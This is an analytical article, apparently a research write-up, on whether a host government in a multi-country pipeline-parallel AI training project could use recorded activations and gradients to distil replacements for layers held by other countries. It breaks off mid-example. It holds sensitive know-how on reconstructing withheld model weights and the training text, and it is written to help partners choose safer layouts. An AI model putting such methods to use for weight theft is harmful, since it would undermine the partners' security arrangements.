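# Training replacement model stages from recorded activations and gradients in multi-country AI training

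## What passes between sites when one model is trained in several countries?

Multi-country AI training means training one AI model on computers in more than one country. Companies already spread large training runs over several data centres, because one place often cannot supply enough power and space for all the chips, and some policy researchers want allied governments to run such projects together. One way to divide the work is to give each country's data centre, or *site*, some of the model's layers, so that no country holds them all. The sites then have to send each other intermediate results throughout training. A *host state*, meaning the government of a country with a site, could record whatever enters and leaves that site. The question is whether it could use the recording to train replacements for the layers it lacks, and whether the recording would also reveal the training text.

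### From text to weight update

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer takes in one vector and uses its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to calculate another of the same length. This output vector is called an *activation*. An activation contains 16,384 numbers in Meta's Llama 3 405B and 7,168 in DeepSeek-V3, according to *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025), an ETH Zürich study of training across data centres.

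After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software compares this prediction with the token that does come next in the training text and computes a score called the *loss*, which is low when the model gave that token a high probability. Back-propagation then works from the loss towards the first layer, using the chain rule to compute two derivatives at every layer.

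The *weight gradient* is the rate at which the loss changes with a layer's weights, summed over all tokens in the batch. The optimizer uses it to adjust those weights. The *activation gradient* is the rate at which the loss changes with an activation, and earlier layers need it to calculate their own weight gradients. Chen and colleagues treat the two calculations as separate jobs, which a machine can run at different times. The separation also matters when a model's layers sit in different countries, because of the two gradients, only the activation gradient has to be sent between them.

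### One batch through three sites

Suppose sites A, B and C are in three different countries. A holds the first third of the model's layers, B the middle third and C the last third. Each block of consecutive layers is a *stage*, and the point where data passes from one site to the next is a *boundary*. Engineers call this arrangement *pipeline parallelism* because they split each batch into microbatches, so that A can start on the second while B works on the first.

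In the training step described below, x is the text of the batch, y is the tokens that actually come next, and w is the weights at a site.

1. Site A computes the activations a₁ = A(x) and sends them to B.
2. Site B computes a₂ = B(a₁) and sends them to C.
3. Site C runs the last layers on a₂, compares the predictions with y and obtains the loss L.
4. Site C computes the activation gradient g₂ = ∂L/∂a₂ and sends it back to B.
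5. Site B computes g₁ = g₂ · ∂a₂/∂a₁ and sends it back to A.
6. Each site works out the weight gradient for its own layers (at B this is g₂ · ∂a₂/∂w) and updates its own weights.

| Site | Receives | Sends | Text it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | g₁ from B | a₁ to B | the input tokens x |
| B | a₁ from A, g₂ from C | a₂ to C, g₁ to A | none |
| C | a₂ from B | g₂ to B | the next tokens y |

The two middle columns contain no weights or weight gradients. The last column shows that A and C handle the training text themselves, since y is x shifted by one token. A host state would have to recover the text from the traffic only at a middle site like B. A *traffic log* is a stored record of the activations and activation gradients that crossed a boundary. Every site changes its weights after every step, so the same sentence would produce different activations early and late in the run, and a log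 made over months comes from a model that kept changing.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a run that worked this way over the ordinary internet. Their company, Pluralis Research, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters (here, the weights) on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. It split the model into seven stages and placed them on 330 contributor nodes, most of them consumer graphics cards, alongside a few machines of its own. Activations and activation gradients passed between stages, while weight gradients stayed on the machine that computed them. Machines holding copies of the same stage averaged their weights from time to time, but only with each other. The loss stayed close to that of a centralised reference run.

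Two details of Agora matter for secrecy. First, coordinating machines that hold no weights relay everything between neighbouring stages, and each keeps the boundary activations of the microbatches it has routed for use in the backward pass. The data that a traffic log would record therefore already passes through the coordinators' memory in ordinary operation, though each coordinator handles only its own share of the batches. Second, the claim that no single party ever possesses the full weights fits the outside contributors well but fits the operator, Pluralis, less well, because its own nodes regularly save checkpoints of the stages to cloud storage. Governments training a model together would have to agree on a trusted operator of this kind or do without one.

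### Why the split has to be by layers

The more familiar way to use several sites is *data parallelism*. Every site holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The sites then exchange weight gradients so that all copies make the same update. This doesn't keep the model from host states, since each has all the weights on its territory from the first step. Some variants save memory by having each machine store only a slice of the weights. In the most extreme of these, machines must fetch the other slices from each other whenever they compute, so the weights travel over the link between sites.

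Engineers can also divide a model within its layers. Tensor parallelism splits the matrix multiplications inside each layer. Expert parallelism distributes the sub-networks, or "experts", of a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of them. Either method would also leave each country with a fraction of the weights. But both require machines to exchange data within every layer, so Chen and colleagues rule them out between data centres. They found connections of only 1.4 to 5 gigabits per second between distant cloud regions, with delays of 30 to 100 milliseconds. *Improving training time and GPU utilization in geo-distributed language model training* (Palak, Reddy and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Microsoft Research, also narrows the options to pipeline and data parallelism. Splitting by layers is therefore the only practical way to keep the weights apart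 on current long-distance networks. A fast enough link would make the other methods possible, though the distance between continents sets a minimum delay that engineering cannot remove.

Each site can still combine methods internally. In the layout that Chen and colleagues describe, a data centre runs many copies of its own stages in parallel and synchronises their weight gradients locally. It sends only activations and activation gradients to the other data centres.

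### How the two kinds of traffic compare

Chen and colleagues also compare how much data each method sends. With pipeline parallelism, each crossing of a boundary carries s × d × n values, where s is the number of tokens in a sequence, d is the width of an activation and n is the number of sequences processed together. With data parallelism, the volume grows with N, the number of parameters.

| Model | s | d | n | Values per pipeline crossing | Parameters N | Ratio |
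|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 8,192 | 16,384 | 128 | 17.2 billion | 406 billion | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4,096 | 7,168 | 128 | 3.8 billion | 685 billion | 182 |

The gap is wider for DeepSeek-V3 because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Extra experts add parameters without widening the activations, so they increase data-parallel traffic but not pipeline traffic.

These ratios overstate the advantage of pipeline parallelism because they compare one microbatch's transfer in one direction with an exchange that data parallelism makes once per training step. A step contains many microbatches. In the configuration that Chen and colleagues simulate for Llama 3 405B, one step covers 2,048 sequences, so about 275 billion activation values go forward over the boundary and the same number of gradient values come back. With data parallelism between two sites, each site sends about 406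 billion values per step. Over a whole step, the advantage falls from a factor of 23.6 to roughly 1.5.

Pipeline parallelism was still up to 3.05 times faster in their simulation when the link carried 4 gigabytes per second. The advantage shrank as the link got faster and became negligible beyond 1,024 gigabytes per second. At 64 gigabytes per second, the pipeline run took only 1.3 times as long as it would have in a single data centre. The simulation assumed that none of the extra data-parallel exchange could overlap with computation, which disadvantages data parallelism.

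Palak and colleagues measured the effect on real hardware at a very small scale, using six graphics processors in three data centres and artificial delays to imitate distance. At a delay of 40 milliseconds, data-parallel training ran more than 15 times slower than within one data centre. Pipeline training also slowed down badly, but less. Much of the slowdown was avoidable because the standard software opened only one connection between each pair of machines. Opening several raised the bandwidth from hundreds of megabits per second to 5 gigabits per second.

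On this evidence, a layer split has little disadvantage compared with conventional data parallelism, and it may well be faster on a slow link. A group of governments could adopt it for secrecy without giving up much else.

### What real multi-site runs use

Where developers of the largest models have disclosed their method, they have so far used data parallelism between sites rather than splitting the model across them. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on the first models of that name, describes splitting the model within each "superpod" of chips and using data parallelism across superpods in several data centres. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports synchronous data-parallel training over several pods of 8,960 chips each, also in multiple data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the governance of such runs, says that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres.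 It presents data parallelism as the way to do this and notes that the distances between the data centres are not public.

Microsoft has been less specific. Its *Infinite scale* (2025) announces a dedicated optical network, built mainly for large training jobs, that joins its new sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin. *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, also from Microsoft, describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". Neither names the kind of parallelism used between the sites.

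The newest work from Google DeepMind weakens the bandwidth argument for pipelines. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that the company trained across four regions of the United States over links of just 2 to 5 gigabits per second. As in related methods, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for a long stretch before reconciling it with the others. In simulated runs over eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional data parallelism. A developer who cares only about cost can therefore train cheaply across distant sites with a method that puts a full set of weights at each one.

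Pipeline parallelism between sites is so far mostly a research topic. *GeoPipe* (2025) runs it between data centres over an optical network, and *GeoTrain* (2026) plans such runs for mixed hardware at scattered sites. Both use it because traffic is confined to the stage boundaries. Agora is the clearest example of a complete training run, but its model is tiny compared with Llama 3 405B, let alone the frontier models of 2026. A frontier model with its layers divided between countries exists only as a design. If partners build one, they will probably do so to prevent any one of them from holding the whole model.

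### The political case for splitting a model

That worry already appears in policy proposals. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), sketches a joint project to build it. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The project's founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Half of the computing power would be in the United States. The project would encrypt the model's weights and distribute parts of them among the founding members, and decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of those members, or six of the nine. The leaders of all the founding members would also have access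 to kill switches for the data centres.

Forethought's reason for both measures is that the United States, as a host state, might take full control of the data centres once the project had created AGI. The proposal's author calls it a work in progress and has since become more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable at all.

The encryption scheme protects weights in storage. The newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests in a note using Shamir's Secret Sharing "or a similar method". Shamir's technique splits a secret into shares so that any group of a chosen size can rebuild it, while a smaller group learns nothing. But this can't protect the weights during training, because the chips need usable weights at every step. If the project trained by data parallelism, the American sites would have complete, working copies in memory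 for the whole run, whatever happened to the stored file afterwards. Dividing the layers between countries is the obvious way to extend the same idea to training, although Forethought does not propose it.

If each site held layers in proportion to its computing power, the division would be uneven, and the American sites would hold about half of the model. A kill switch could stop the machines when a host state seized them, but it would not erase a traffic log that the state had already copied elsewhere.

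### Who can read the traffic

An outsider, such as the intelligence service of a country with no part in the project, faces a very different task from a host state. It might tap the cable between two sites, but any serious project would encrypt that link, so the tap would yield only ciphertext and perhaps some hints from the timing and size of the messages.

A host state with legal authority over the operator, or with its own people in the building, could read activations at the site without tapping the cable. Encrypting the link would not prevent this, because the chips compute on unencrypted numbers. The site has to decrypt incoming activations before it can use them, and its outgoing activations are readable until they are encrypted. In the set-up that Palak and colleagues tested, the machine also copied outgoing data from the graphics processor to the main processor, which ran the long-distance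 connection. Special hardware that shields a computation from the building's owner might keep the data from the state, but it would have to withstand unlimited physical access.

From here on, "the host state" means a government with this kind of access. It can read, unencrypted, everything its own site sends and receives, store as much of that traffic as it can afford, and copy the weights of the stage on its territory. It cannot access machines in other countries, and it lets training proceed normally, because tampering could alert its partners and would damage the model it hopes to reproduce. A host state at site B would have the middle third of the model and a log of the traffic exchanged with the stages on either side. The stages at A and C are its *missing stages*.

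## Which missing layers can a host state match with recorded inputs and outputs?

The most direct way to replace a missing stage is *layer-wise distillation*, which trains new layers (the *substitute stage*) to reproduce the recorded outputs of the original layers (the *teacher*) from the same inputs. If the missing stage turns an input u into an output v, the state runs its substitute on u, measures how far the result is from v, and adjusts the substitute's weights to reduce the difference. It repeats this over a very large number of examples.

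Each example must include both u and v for the same text at the same point in training, because the substitute learns to produce the recorded output from the recorded input. It must also cover a whole sequence, because attention, the part of each layer that combines information across tokens, makes a token's activation depend on the tokens before it. Mixture-of-experts models are no harder to record, because complete activations still cross the boundaries between stages, as Tao, Bhagia and colleagues explain in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on the Allen Institute for AI's training software.

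### What each site can record

Only neighbouring stages in a pipeline exchange data, as Avesani, Gu and colleagues explain in *The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial on training traffic. The input-output pairs that a host state can collect therefore depend on its position in the pipeline.

A host state at site A has the text x, its own output a₁ and the gradient g₁ that B sends back. It has the inputs to the missing layers but receives none of their outputs. The gradients carry some information about those layers, but they are not outputs that a substitute can copy. The state could train new layers to predict the next tokens in the text from a₁, but this would be ordinary training of two thirds of a model, with the first third already trained. Distillation would need C's predictions, which contain a probability for every token in the vocabulary, whereas the text gives only the one token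 that came next.

At site B, the state has only half of each input-output pair for the missing stages. It has the outputs of A's layers (a₁) but not the text that produced them, and the inputs to C's layers but not the resulting predictions. If it could reconstruct the text from a₁, it would have complete pairs for A's layers. It would also know the correct next tokens, but not C's predictions.

The state hosting site C is in a much stronger position because the site needs the next tokens, or *labels*, to compute the loss. *pretrain gpt2* (2022), a script derived from NVIDIA's Megatron-LM training software, makes the inputs and the labels from the same sequence. From "the cat sat on the mat", the inputs would be "the cat sat on the" and the labels "cat sat on the mat". A state with only the labels would lack only the first token of each sequence. Site C's host also records a₂, so it has the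 input and the output of A's and B's layers taken together.

| Host state at | Missing layers | Their input | Their output | Complete pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | a₁ | a₂ (unavailable) | No |
| A | B and C together | a₁ | C's predictions (unavailable) | No |
| B | A | text x (unavailable) | a₁ | Only if the state can recover the text |
| B | C | a₂ | C's predictions (unavailable) | No |
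| C | B | a₁ (unavailable) | a₂ | No |
| C | A and B together | text x, from the labels | a₂ | Yes |

The state at C never receives a₁, so it can't train separate substitutes for A and B, but one large substitute for both would complete the model. Adding more sites to the chain does not weaken the last state's position. If nine countries each held a ninth of the layers, the last would have complete input-output pairs for the other eight ninths, though only as a single block.

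Host states could also pool their logs. A and C together have a₁ and a₂, which gives them complete pairs for B. B and C together have the text and a₁, which gives them complete pairs for A. A and B together still lack complete pairs for C, because C's predictions never leave site C. A single government with two sites would have the same advantage as two cooperating governments. This could easily happen in a project like the one Forethought proposes, which would have half of its computing power in the United States.

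### Where training software delivers the text

The table assumes that the text goes only to the pipeline's first and last sites and that predictions stay at the last site. Widely used training software mostly works this way, but some exceptions matter.

At site C, the state would often get the text directly, without having to work it out from the labels. In DeepSpeed, Microsoft's training library, the first and last stages both load the full batch, then the first keeps the inputs and the last keeps the labels. *【Megatron-LM源码分析(五)】* (2026), a Chinese-language walkthrough of Megatron-LM, shows that at either end of the pipeline, one machine in each group reads both inputs and labels before passing on what its stage needs. DeepSpeed also stores each microbatch's labels under the same buffer number as the activations that arrive from the previous stage, so the labels and activations are already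 matched in the memory of site C's machines.

Middle stages in Megatron-LM normally get no part of the batch, but settings can change this. NVIDIA's *bridge.training.gpt_step*, which documents a related library, lists an option that gives every stage all the standard training data. With that option on, site B would receive the text and so have complete input-output pairs for A's layers. A stage may also need the input tokens if it contains layers for multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead. Some middle stages need information about how the software has packed documents into a sequence, from which the state could learn the documents' lengths but not their contents.

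PyTorch, the general-purpose library on which much of this software runs, leaves more to the programmer. In the example in PyTorch's *Pipeline Parallelism* (2025), only the first machine passes in the input. PyTorch's source code computes the loss only at the last stage. In a real run, the project's own data-loading code would determine where the text goes, so partners would have to inspect that code as well as the library.

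A little information about the predictions can leave the last site. DeepSpeed sends the average loss for each batch back to every stage, although the schedules in NVIDIA's *pipeline_parallel package* return the losses only at the last site. In the Llama 3 configuration that Chen and colleagues simulated, a batch contains about 16.8 million tokens, so one average holds far too little information to train a substitute to copy the original's predictions. A state at site A could still use the average to score its own substitutes, by running them on the same text and checking how close their loss came to the original's.

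Reinforcement learning, which developers often use after the main training run, is a larger exception. The model writes its own text during this phase, and each new token must pass through the first layers before the model can produce the next one. If the same split is in use, site A therefore receives samples of C's predictions. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.models.megatron.pipeline_parallel* documents a general function for sending data from the last stage to all the others. If a project used it to send full token probabilities, A would have complete input-output pairs for B and C together, and B would have them for C.

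Two more features of DeepSpeed affect what a state could collect:

- **Evaluation runs.** The library can run test batches through the pipeline without updating the weights. Pairs from these batches all come from one version of the model, unlike pairs recorded during training.
- **Shared vocabulary weights.** Some models use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and to make predictions at the end. Sites A and C would then both hold this matrix, and DeepSpeed combines their weight gradients for it. Site A would have the last piece of C's stage from the outset, though not the layers before it. The Megatron-LM script also shares the matrix unless the operator turns sharing off.

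### How interleaved schedules expose more layers

In the simple pipeline, with one block of layers per site, machines sit idle while the pipeline fills at the start of a batch and empties at the end. An *interleaved schedule* shortens this idle time by giving each machine several smaller blocks from different parts of the model, so that each microbatch passes through the machines more than once. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) gives an example in which a machine holds layers 1, 2, 9 and 10 instead of layers 1 to 4.

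*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) works through a case with 12 blocks of layers on three stages. Splitting each stage in two makes the pipeline fill and empty twice as fast but raises the number of boundaries from two to five. If sites A, B and C used this arrangement for a 12-layer model, A would hold layers 1–2 and 7–8. It would send the activations after layer 2 and receive the activations after layer 6, which are the input and output of layers 3–6. A would therefore have complete pairs for four layers that it could not match at all in the simple pipeline.

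This arrangement is called *loop placement* because the microbatches always visit the machines in the same order. A *V-shaped* placement reverses the order halfway through. With two machines, as in *BitPipe* (2024), the first machine holds blocks 1 and 4 and the second holds blocks 2 and 3. The first machine therefore handles both the input to block 2 and the output of block 3.

The table below shows each layout for a 12-layer model at three sites, assuming that only the sites with the first and last layers get the text.

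| Layout | Site | Layers held | Missing layers with complete pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | A | 1–4 | none |
| Simple | B | 5–8 | none |
| Simple | C | 9–12 | 1–8 |
| Loop | A | 1–2, 7–8 | 3–6 |
| Loop | B | 3–4, 9–10 | 5–8 |
| Loop | C | 5–6, 11–12 | 1–4, 7–10 |
| V-shaped | A | 1–2, 11–12 | 3–10 |
| V-shaped | B | 3–4, 9–10 | 5–8 |
| V-shaped | C | 5–8 | none |

Loop placement is the worst of the three for secrecy. Every site has complete input-output pairs for at least half of the layers it lacks, and C's missing layers form two blocks of four instead of one block of eight. With the V shape, the site in the strongest position is A instead of C. A holds both ends of the model and computes the loss, while C loses access to the text and has no complete pairs.

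*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes DualPipe as running two pipelines in opposite directions over the same devices. If a project did this across three sites, A, B and C, then A and C would each hold the first and last thirds of the model and have complete input-output pairs for the middle third. DualPipe also doubles the parameter storage needed on each device, according to Tao and colleagues.

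Partners who plan for slow links have a good reason not to interleave layers between countries, because five crossings instead of two mean 2.5 times as much traffic for each microbatch. But they could interleave anyway by carrying over settings from a single data centre. Five of the seven schedules that PyTorch documents put more than one stage on each machine. The Allen Institute's software assigns layers by machine number and does not check where the machines are. If each country contributed two machines to a six-machine pipeline and the operator chose loop placement with two blocks per machine, the countries would get exactly the layers in the loop rows of the table.

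Memory is another reason to interleave. In an example by Tao and colleagues with four machines and eight microbatches, the first machine must store up to 11 sets of activations at once with loop placement, while every machine stores at most six with a V shape. An engineer short of memory might therefore choose the V shape without considering what it reveals to the first site.

### Choosing a layout

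Every layout needs at least one site to compute the loss. That site must have the labels and receive activations that depend on all the earlier layers. It can therefore collect complete input-output pairs for every layer it lacks, unless some further protection hides the data from the host state. Rearranging the layers only changes which site can do this.

The partners' most important decision is therefore where to compute the loss. If the United States held half of the layers and also computed the loss, it would have complete pairs for the other half. A smaller member that computed the loss would have complete pairs for nearly the whole model. The best candidate is a country that the others would trust with all the weights, or one whose site they can inspect most closely.

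A less trusted state should have a site at the start or in the middle of a simple pipeline. The start is safer for the weights because the state gets no outputs from the missing layers, but it does get all the training text. A middle site keeps the text from the state only if the state can't recover it from the activations. Recovering the text would also expose the earlier layers.

Each country's layers should be consecutive, with interleaving only inside a site. Countries likely to share intelligence should hold neighbouring stages, so that no other country's layers lie between theirs. If neither of two neighbours is the last site, they gain no complete input-output pairs by pooling their logs, unless they can recover text.

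The partners could also put more layers in the last stage, since no other site can match those layers during ordinary training. Engineers tend to put fewer there. Tao and colleagues give the last stage one fewer block when making predictions would slow it down, because the slowest stage holds up the whole pipeline. A last site with more chips could take extra layers without causing a delay, but the partners would then be trusting its host with even more of the model.

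## How well can a substitute stage be trained by layer-wise distillation?

In a simple three-site pipeline, the state hosting site C has the best material for layer-wise distillation because it has the training text and the activations a₂ that the missing layers computed from that text. Most of the evidence on what new layers can learn from such pairs comes from engineers who compress language models by replacing some layers with ones that need less compute and training the replacements on recorded activations. Their task is similar, but they have the whole original model, and a host state does not.

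### The training procedure

Layer-wise distillation adjusts a substitute until its output v′ for each recorded input u is close to the recorded output v. The state must first choose the substitute's starting weights and a loss that measures how far v′ is from v. It can do all the training without contacting the other sites. At site C the input is text, so the substitute also needs a table that turns tokens into vectors. C already has this table if the model uses the same vocabulary matrix at its input and output ends.

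The largest published use of the method is by Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024), in *Puzzle*, a project at NVIDIA to make large models cheaper to run. Their loss is

L = MSE(v, v′) / MSE(v, 0),

where MSE, the mean squared error, is the average of the squared differences between the corresponding numbers in two vectors. The denominator is the error of a substitute that outputs only zeros. A loss of 0 therefore means a perfect copy, and a loss of 1 means the substitute does no better than zeros.

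Bercovich and colleagues could record the input and output of every layer, so they split the job into many small problems and solved them in parallel. They credit part of the method's speed to how simple each problem is. The host state's traffic log would contain only what crossed the boundaries between sites. If an 80-layer model were split into equal thirds, the state at C would have to train about 53 layers as one block, with a target only at the far end. It would have to backpropagate the loss through all of them, as in ordinary training.

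Distillation would give the state one advantage over ordinary training, because each token comes with a full vector to copy rather than just the identity of the next token. The substitute should therefore need fewer tokens than the original layers did, but the experiments described below don't measure how many fewer a block of this size would need.

### Why a low error can mislead

In most language models, a layer computes an update f(u) from its input u and outputs u + f(u). The output may therefore be close to the input, so a substitute could achieve a low loss by copying its input, without learning anything.

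For example, suppose u has length 10 and the missing stage adds an update of length 2 at right angles to it. The squared length of v is 100 + 4 = 104. Copying u leaves a squared error of 4, so the normalised loss is 4/104, or 3.8%. A substitute that gets half of the update right has a loss of 1/104, or just under 1%. An engineer who saw only that figure might think the substitute was almost perfect, even though it misses half of the update.

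Real layers can behave like this. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models*, measured the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output in four models with between 1.3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the example above it would be 0.98. All four models had runs of consecutive layers with high similarity, which the team treated as the best candidates for removal.

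A more informative measure compares the error with the size of the update, v − u. Copying the input then scores 1, and getting half of the update right scores 0.25. Two methods for repairing models with missing layers also take the update as their target. Bahri, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *SHIFT-LLM Distribution Shift Correction in Depth-Pruned LLMs* that this is easier than reconstructing the whole output, because the unchanged part doesn't have to be learned. Yun, Jo and colleagues (2026) show in *Ghosted Layers* that the two targets are equivalent for an unrestricted linear repair. So targeting the update may make training easier, but it doesn't by itself make a better copy possible.

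Copying the input would probably inflate the results most for short stages in the middle of a model, such as those that interleaved schedules create. It should matter less for a block that runs from raw text to a₂, because two thirds of a model changes its input much more than a few layers do.

The state would do better to judge a substitute by the model's final predictions. The state at C could easily do this by running the recorded a₂ through its own last layers to get the original model's predictions, doing the same with the substitute's output, and comparing the two. Bercovich and colleagues rated their replacement blocks with this kind of comparison, and it led to better models than ratings based on how well the modified model predicted text.

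### What Puzzle achieved

Bercovich and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with 80 layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. For every layer, the team prepared versions of both parts that needed less computation, and trained each version on one billion tokens to match the original part. They then used a search program to choose one version of each part per layer, so that the assembled model would meet a speed target with as little loss of quality as possible. The resulting model, Nemotron-51B, has about 51 billion parameters. Finally, the team trained it end to end on 45 billion tokens to match the original model's predictions and internal activations.

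The table gives scores on two tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25. MT-Bench rates conversations out of 10.

| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Original 70B model | 81.66 | 8.93 |
| Parts deleted, no block-wise training | 75.40 | not given |
| Replacements after block-wise training | 78.39 | 8.67 |
| The same model after end-to-end training | 80.20 | 8.99 |
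| Original design with random weights, after 10 billion tokens | 23.42 | 0.95 |

Block-wise training alone brought the model within 3.3 points of the original on MMLU, and end-to-end training reduced the gap to 1.5 points. Meta had trained the original on more than 15 trillion tokens. In a separate comparison, block-wise training on 0.25 billion tokens did almost as well on MMLU as training on 1 billion, scoring 78.27 against 78.54. The longer training helped more with conversation, where the score rose from 8.51 to 8.98.

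These results are impressive for compression, but they are much weaker evidence about a host state's chances, because the replacement parts started with the original model's weights. To shrink a feed-forward part, the team ranked its internal channels by their effect on the output and kept the most important. To shrink an attention part, it averaged some of the original weights together. Training then had to repair the damage this caused. A host state has no copy of the missing layers, so it could not start this way.

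The search also left layers 16 to 42, about a third of the model, at full capacity. The full-capacity option was the original part itself, so these layers needed no replacement.

Another reason for caution is that when the search could only delete parts, with no replacements and no training, the model still scored 75.40 at about the same speed. Trained replacements therefore added only 3 points, and most of the score came from the remaining layers. The state at C would have only the last third of the original model.

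The last row of the table is only weak evidence for the safeguard, although its result is much more favourable than the others. A 70B model that started from random weights stayed near chance after training on 10 billion tokens, but that was less than 0.1% of the original's training data. The test was a baseline for the search program and did not isolate block-wise training, so it doesn't show how well randomly initialised layers would learn from recorded activations.

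### Starting without the original weights

Chen, Hu and colleagues compared starting weights directly in one experiment. Their method, LLM-Streamline, removes several consecutive layers and trains one small network to replace them. The network learns from the activations entering the first removed layer and those leaving the last. A host state would train a substitute in much the same way, using data only from the two ends of the gap.

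The team removed about a quarter of Llama2-7B's parameters and trained the replacements on 30,000 pieces of text. When the replacement was a single standard Transformer layer (attention plus feed-forward), they tried several ways of setting its initial weights. The table shows average accuracy on 12 multiple-choice tests and "stability", the team's measure of how often the compressed model and the original were both right or both wrong on a question, with more weight on questions where the original was confident.

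| Replacement for the removed layers | Accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| None needed (original model) | 49.2 | 100 |
| Nothing | 44.0 | 73.2 |
| Layer with random starting weights | 45.1 | 81.2 |
| Layer copied from the first removed layer | 45.2 | 82.7 |
| Layer copied from the last removed layer | 45.6 | 81.9 |
| Small feed-forward network, random starting weights | 45.8 | 83.7 |

Random starting weights did almost as well as inherited ones, but this only weakly answers the main objection to using Puzzle as evidence. Removing the layers lowered accuracy by 5.2 points and the best replacement recovered only 1.8 of them, so there was little room for the starting weights to make a difference. The removed layers were also the ones that changed their input least. The Transformer layer's loss was still falling when training stopped, so these scores may not be the best it could reach.

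The multiple-choice average also does not show a serious loss of mathematical ability. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require written working, the original model scored 16.5. The score fell to 1.97 with the layers removed, and was only 2.16 with the feed-forward network in their place and 1.82 with the Transformer layer. Chen, Hu and colleagues report that much more training gradually restores this ability. A host state that tested its substitute only on multiple-choice questions could badly overestimate the substitute's ability.

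An older study gives stronger evidence that starting weights can become unimportant. In *How to Distill your BERT*, Wang, Weissweiler and colleagues (2023) trained six-layer copies of BERT, a small language model from Google. Some copies started with random weights and others with the first six layers of the original. Training lasted 100,000 steps, or up to 13 billion tokens. They then trained each copy further on a set of language tasks and averaged the scores.

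Copies trained to match the original's last-layer activations for every token scored 79.7 from a random start and 79.9 from an inherited start. With only one summary token to match per text, the scores were 73.4 and 77.9, respectively. Matching every token seems to have made up for the poor start. A traffic log makes this possible because it contains the activations of every token in a sequence.

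This experiment resembles the position of the state at C in that the new layers started with random weights and were trained to turn text into a single set of recorded activations, with no intermediate targets. But BERT is tiny by current standards, and a copy with half as many layers was not meant to be exact. Further training on each task may also have hidden differences between the copies.

Starting weights mattered far more when training was short. Wang and colleagues also trained three-layer copies separately for each task. With one common training method, the average score was 71.8 or 79.4, depending on which of the original's layers supplied the starting weights. They suggest that the advantage of a good start fades as distillation gets longer. If so, a host state without the original weights could still get a good copy, but would need many more tokens than Puzzle did.

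A host state might not have to start from random weights, either. It could initialize the substitute with copies of the layers from its own stage, which have the same shape and work with activations in the same format. The experiments above copied weights from the layers being replaced, so they don't show how much copying other layers would help.

None of these studies trains full-size blocks of a large language model from random weights to match recorded activations. Puzzle trains blocks of that size but starts from the original weights, while LLM-Streamline and the BERT study include training from random weights but use small networks. The result that matters most for the safeguard therefore has to be inferred from both kinds of experiment.

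### How simple a replacement can be

Some recent methods fill the gap left by removed layers without gradual training. Yun and colleagues recorded activations before and after the removed layers and calculated the best linear map from the first to the second. This map multiplies each token's activation by a fixed matrix, which standard algebra gives in one step. They estimated the matrix from just 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens each.

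With 7 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B missing, the linear repair raised average accuracy on nine commonsense tests from 42.60 to 60.01, against 67.77 for the original model. The gain is large for so little data, partly because the choice of layers had caused much of the damage. ShortGPT, a different selection method, also removed seven layers, and its model scored 57.14 without any repair. With 11 layers missing, the linear repair reached only 53.92.

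Bahri and colleagues fit a similar map for each removed layer and tested the method on four models with six ways of choosing the layers. The maps raised scores in 22 of the 24 combinations, by up to 15.7 points, but lowered one by 4.4 points. The best repaired version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 62.21, compared with 71.03 for the original.

A linear map of this kind processes each token separately, so it can't move information between tokens as attention does. It can successfully replace only layers that do little of this. Compression engineers can choose such layers to remove, but a host state has to replace whatever layers its partners withheld, including those that are hardest to copy.

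How hard a layer is to copy also seems to depend on the task. In *Distill-then-Replace*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained simpler substitutes for the attention parts of three models, using block-wise distillation on about 100 million tokens. They kept the original feed-forward parts and did no end-to-end training afterwards. They then swapped in the substitutes one layer at a time, checking performance on a particular task after each swap. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the best-scoring version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had substitutes in 13 of its 32 layers. For GSM8K, the best-scoring versions of all three models had substitutes in only one to three layers. More replacements may have been tolerable, since the search was designed to maximise the score rather than the number of replacements. Still, the pattern is consistent with the collapse in LLM-Streamline's mathematics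 performance.

Substitutes may also be harder to train for larger models. In *From Sparsity to Simplicity*, Ren, Collins and colleagues (2026) replaced all the attention in image-recognition models with simpler components. The replacements worked well in small models but fell more clearly short of the originals as the models grew. A host state could instead use the same design as the missing layers. Its substitute would then have enough capacity in principle, and the difficulty would be finding the right weights.

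### How errors build up between substitutes

Block-wise training has a weakness that appears only when the blocks are joined. Each block learns from the original model's activations, but in the assembled model it receives the output of another substitute. If that output is slightly wrong, the block gets an input unlike those it learned from.

Suppose a model has three blocks that each double a number, so 1 becomes 2, then 4, then 8. A state trains three substitutes that each multiply by 2.1 instead.

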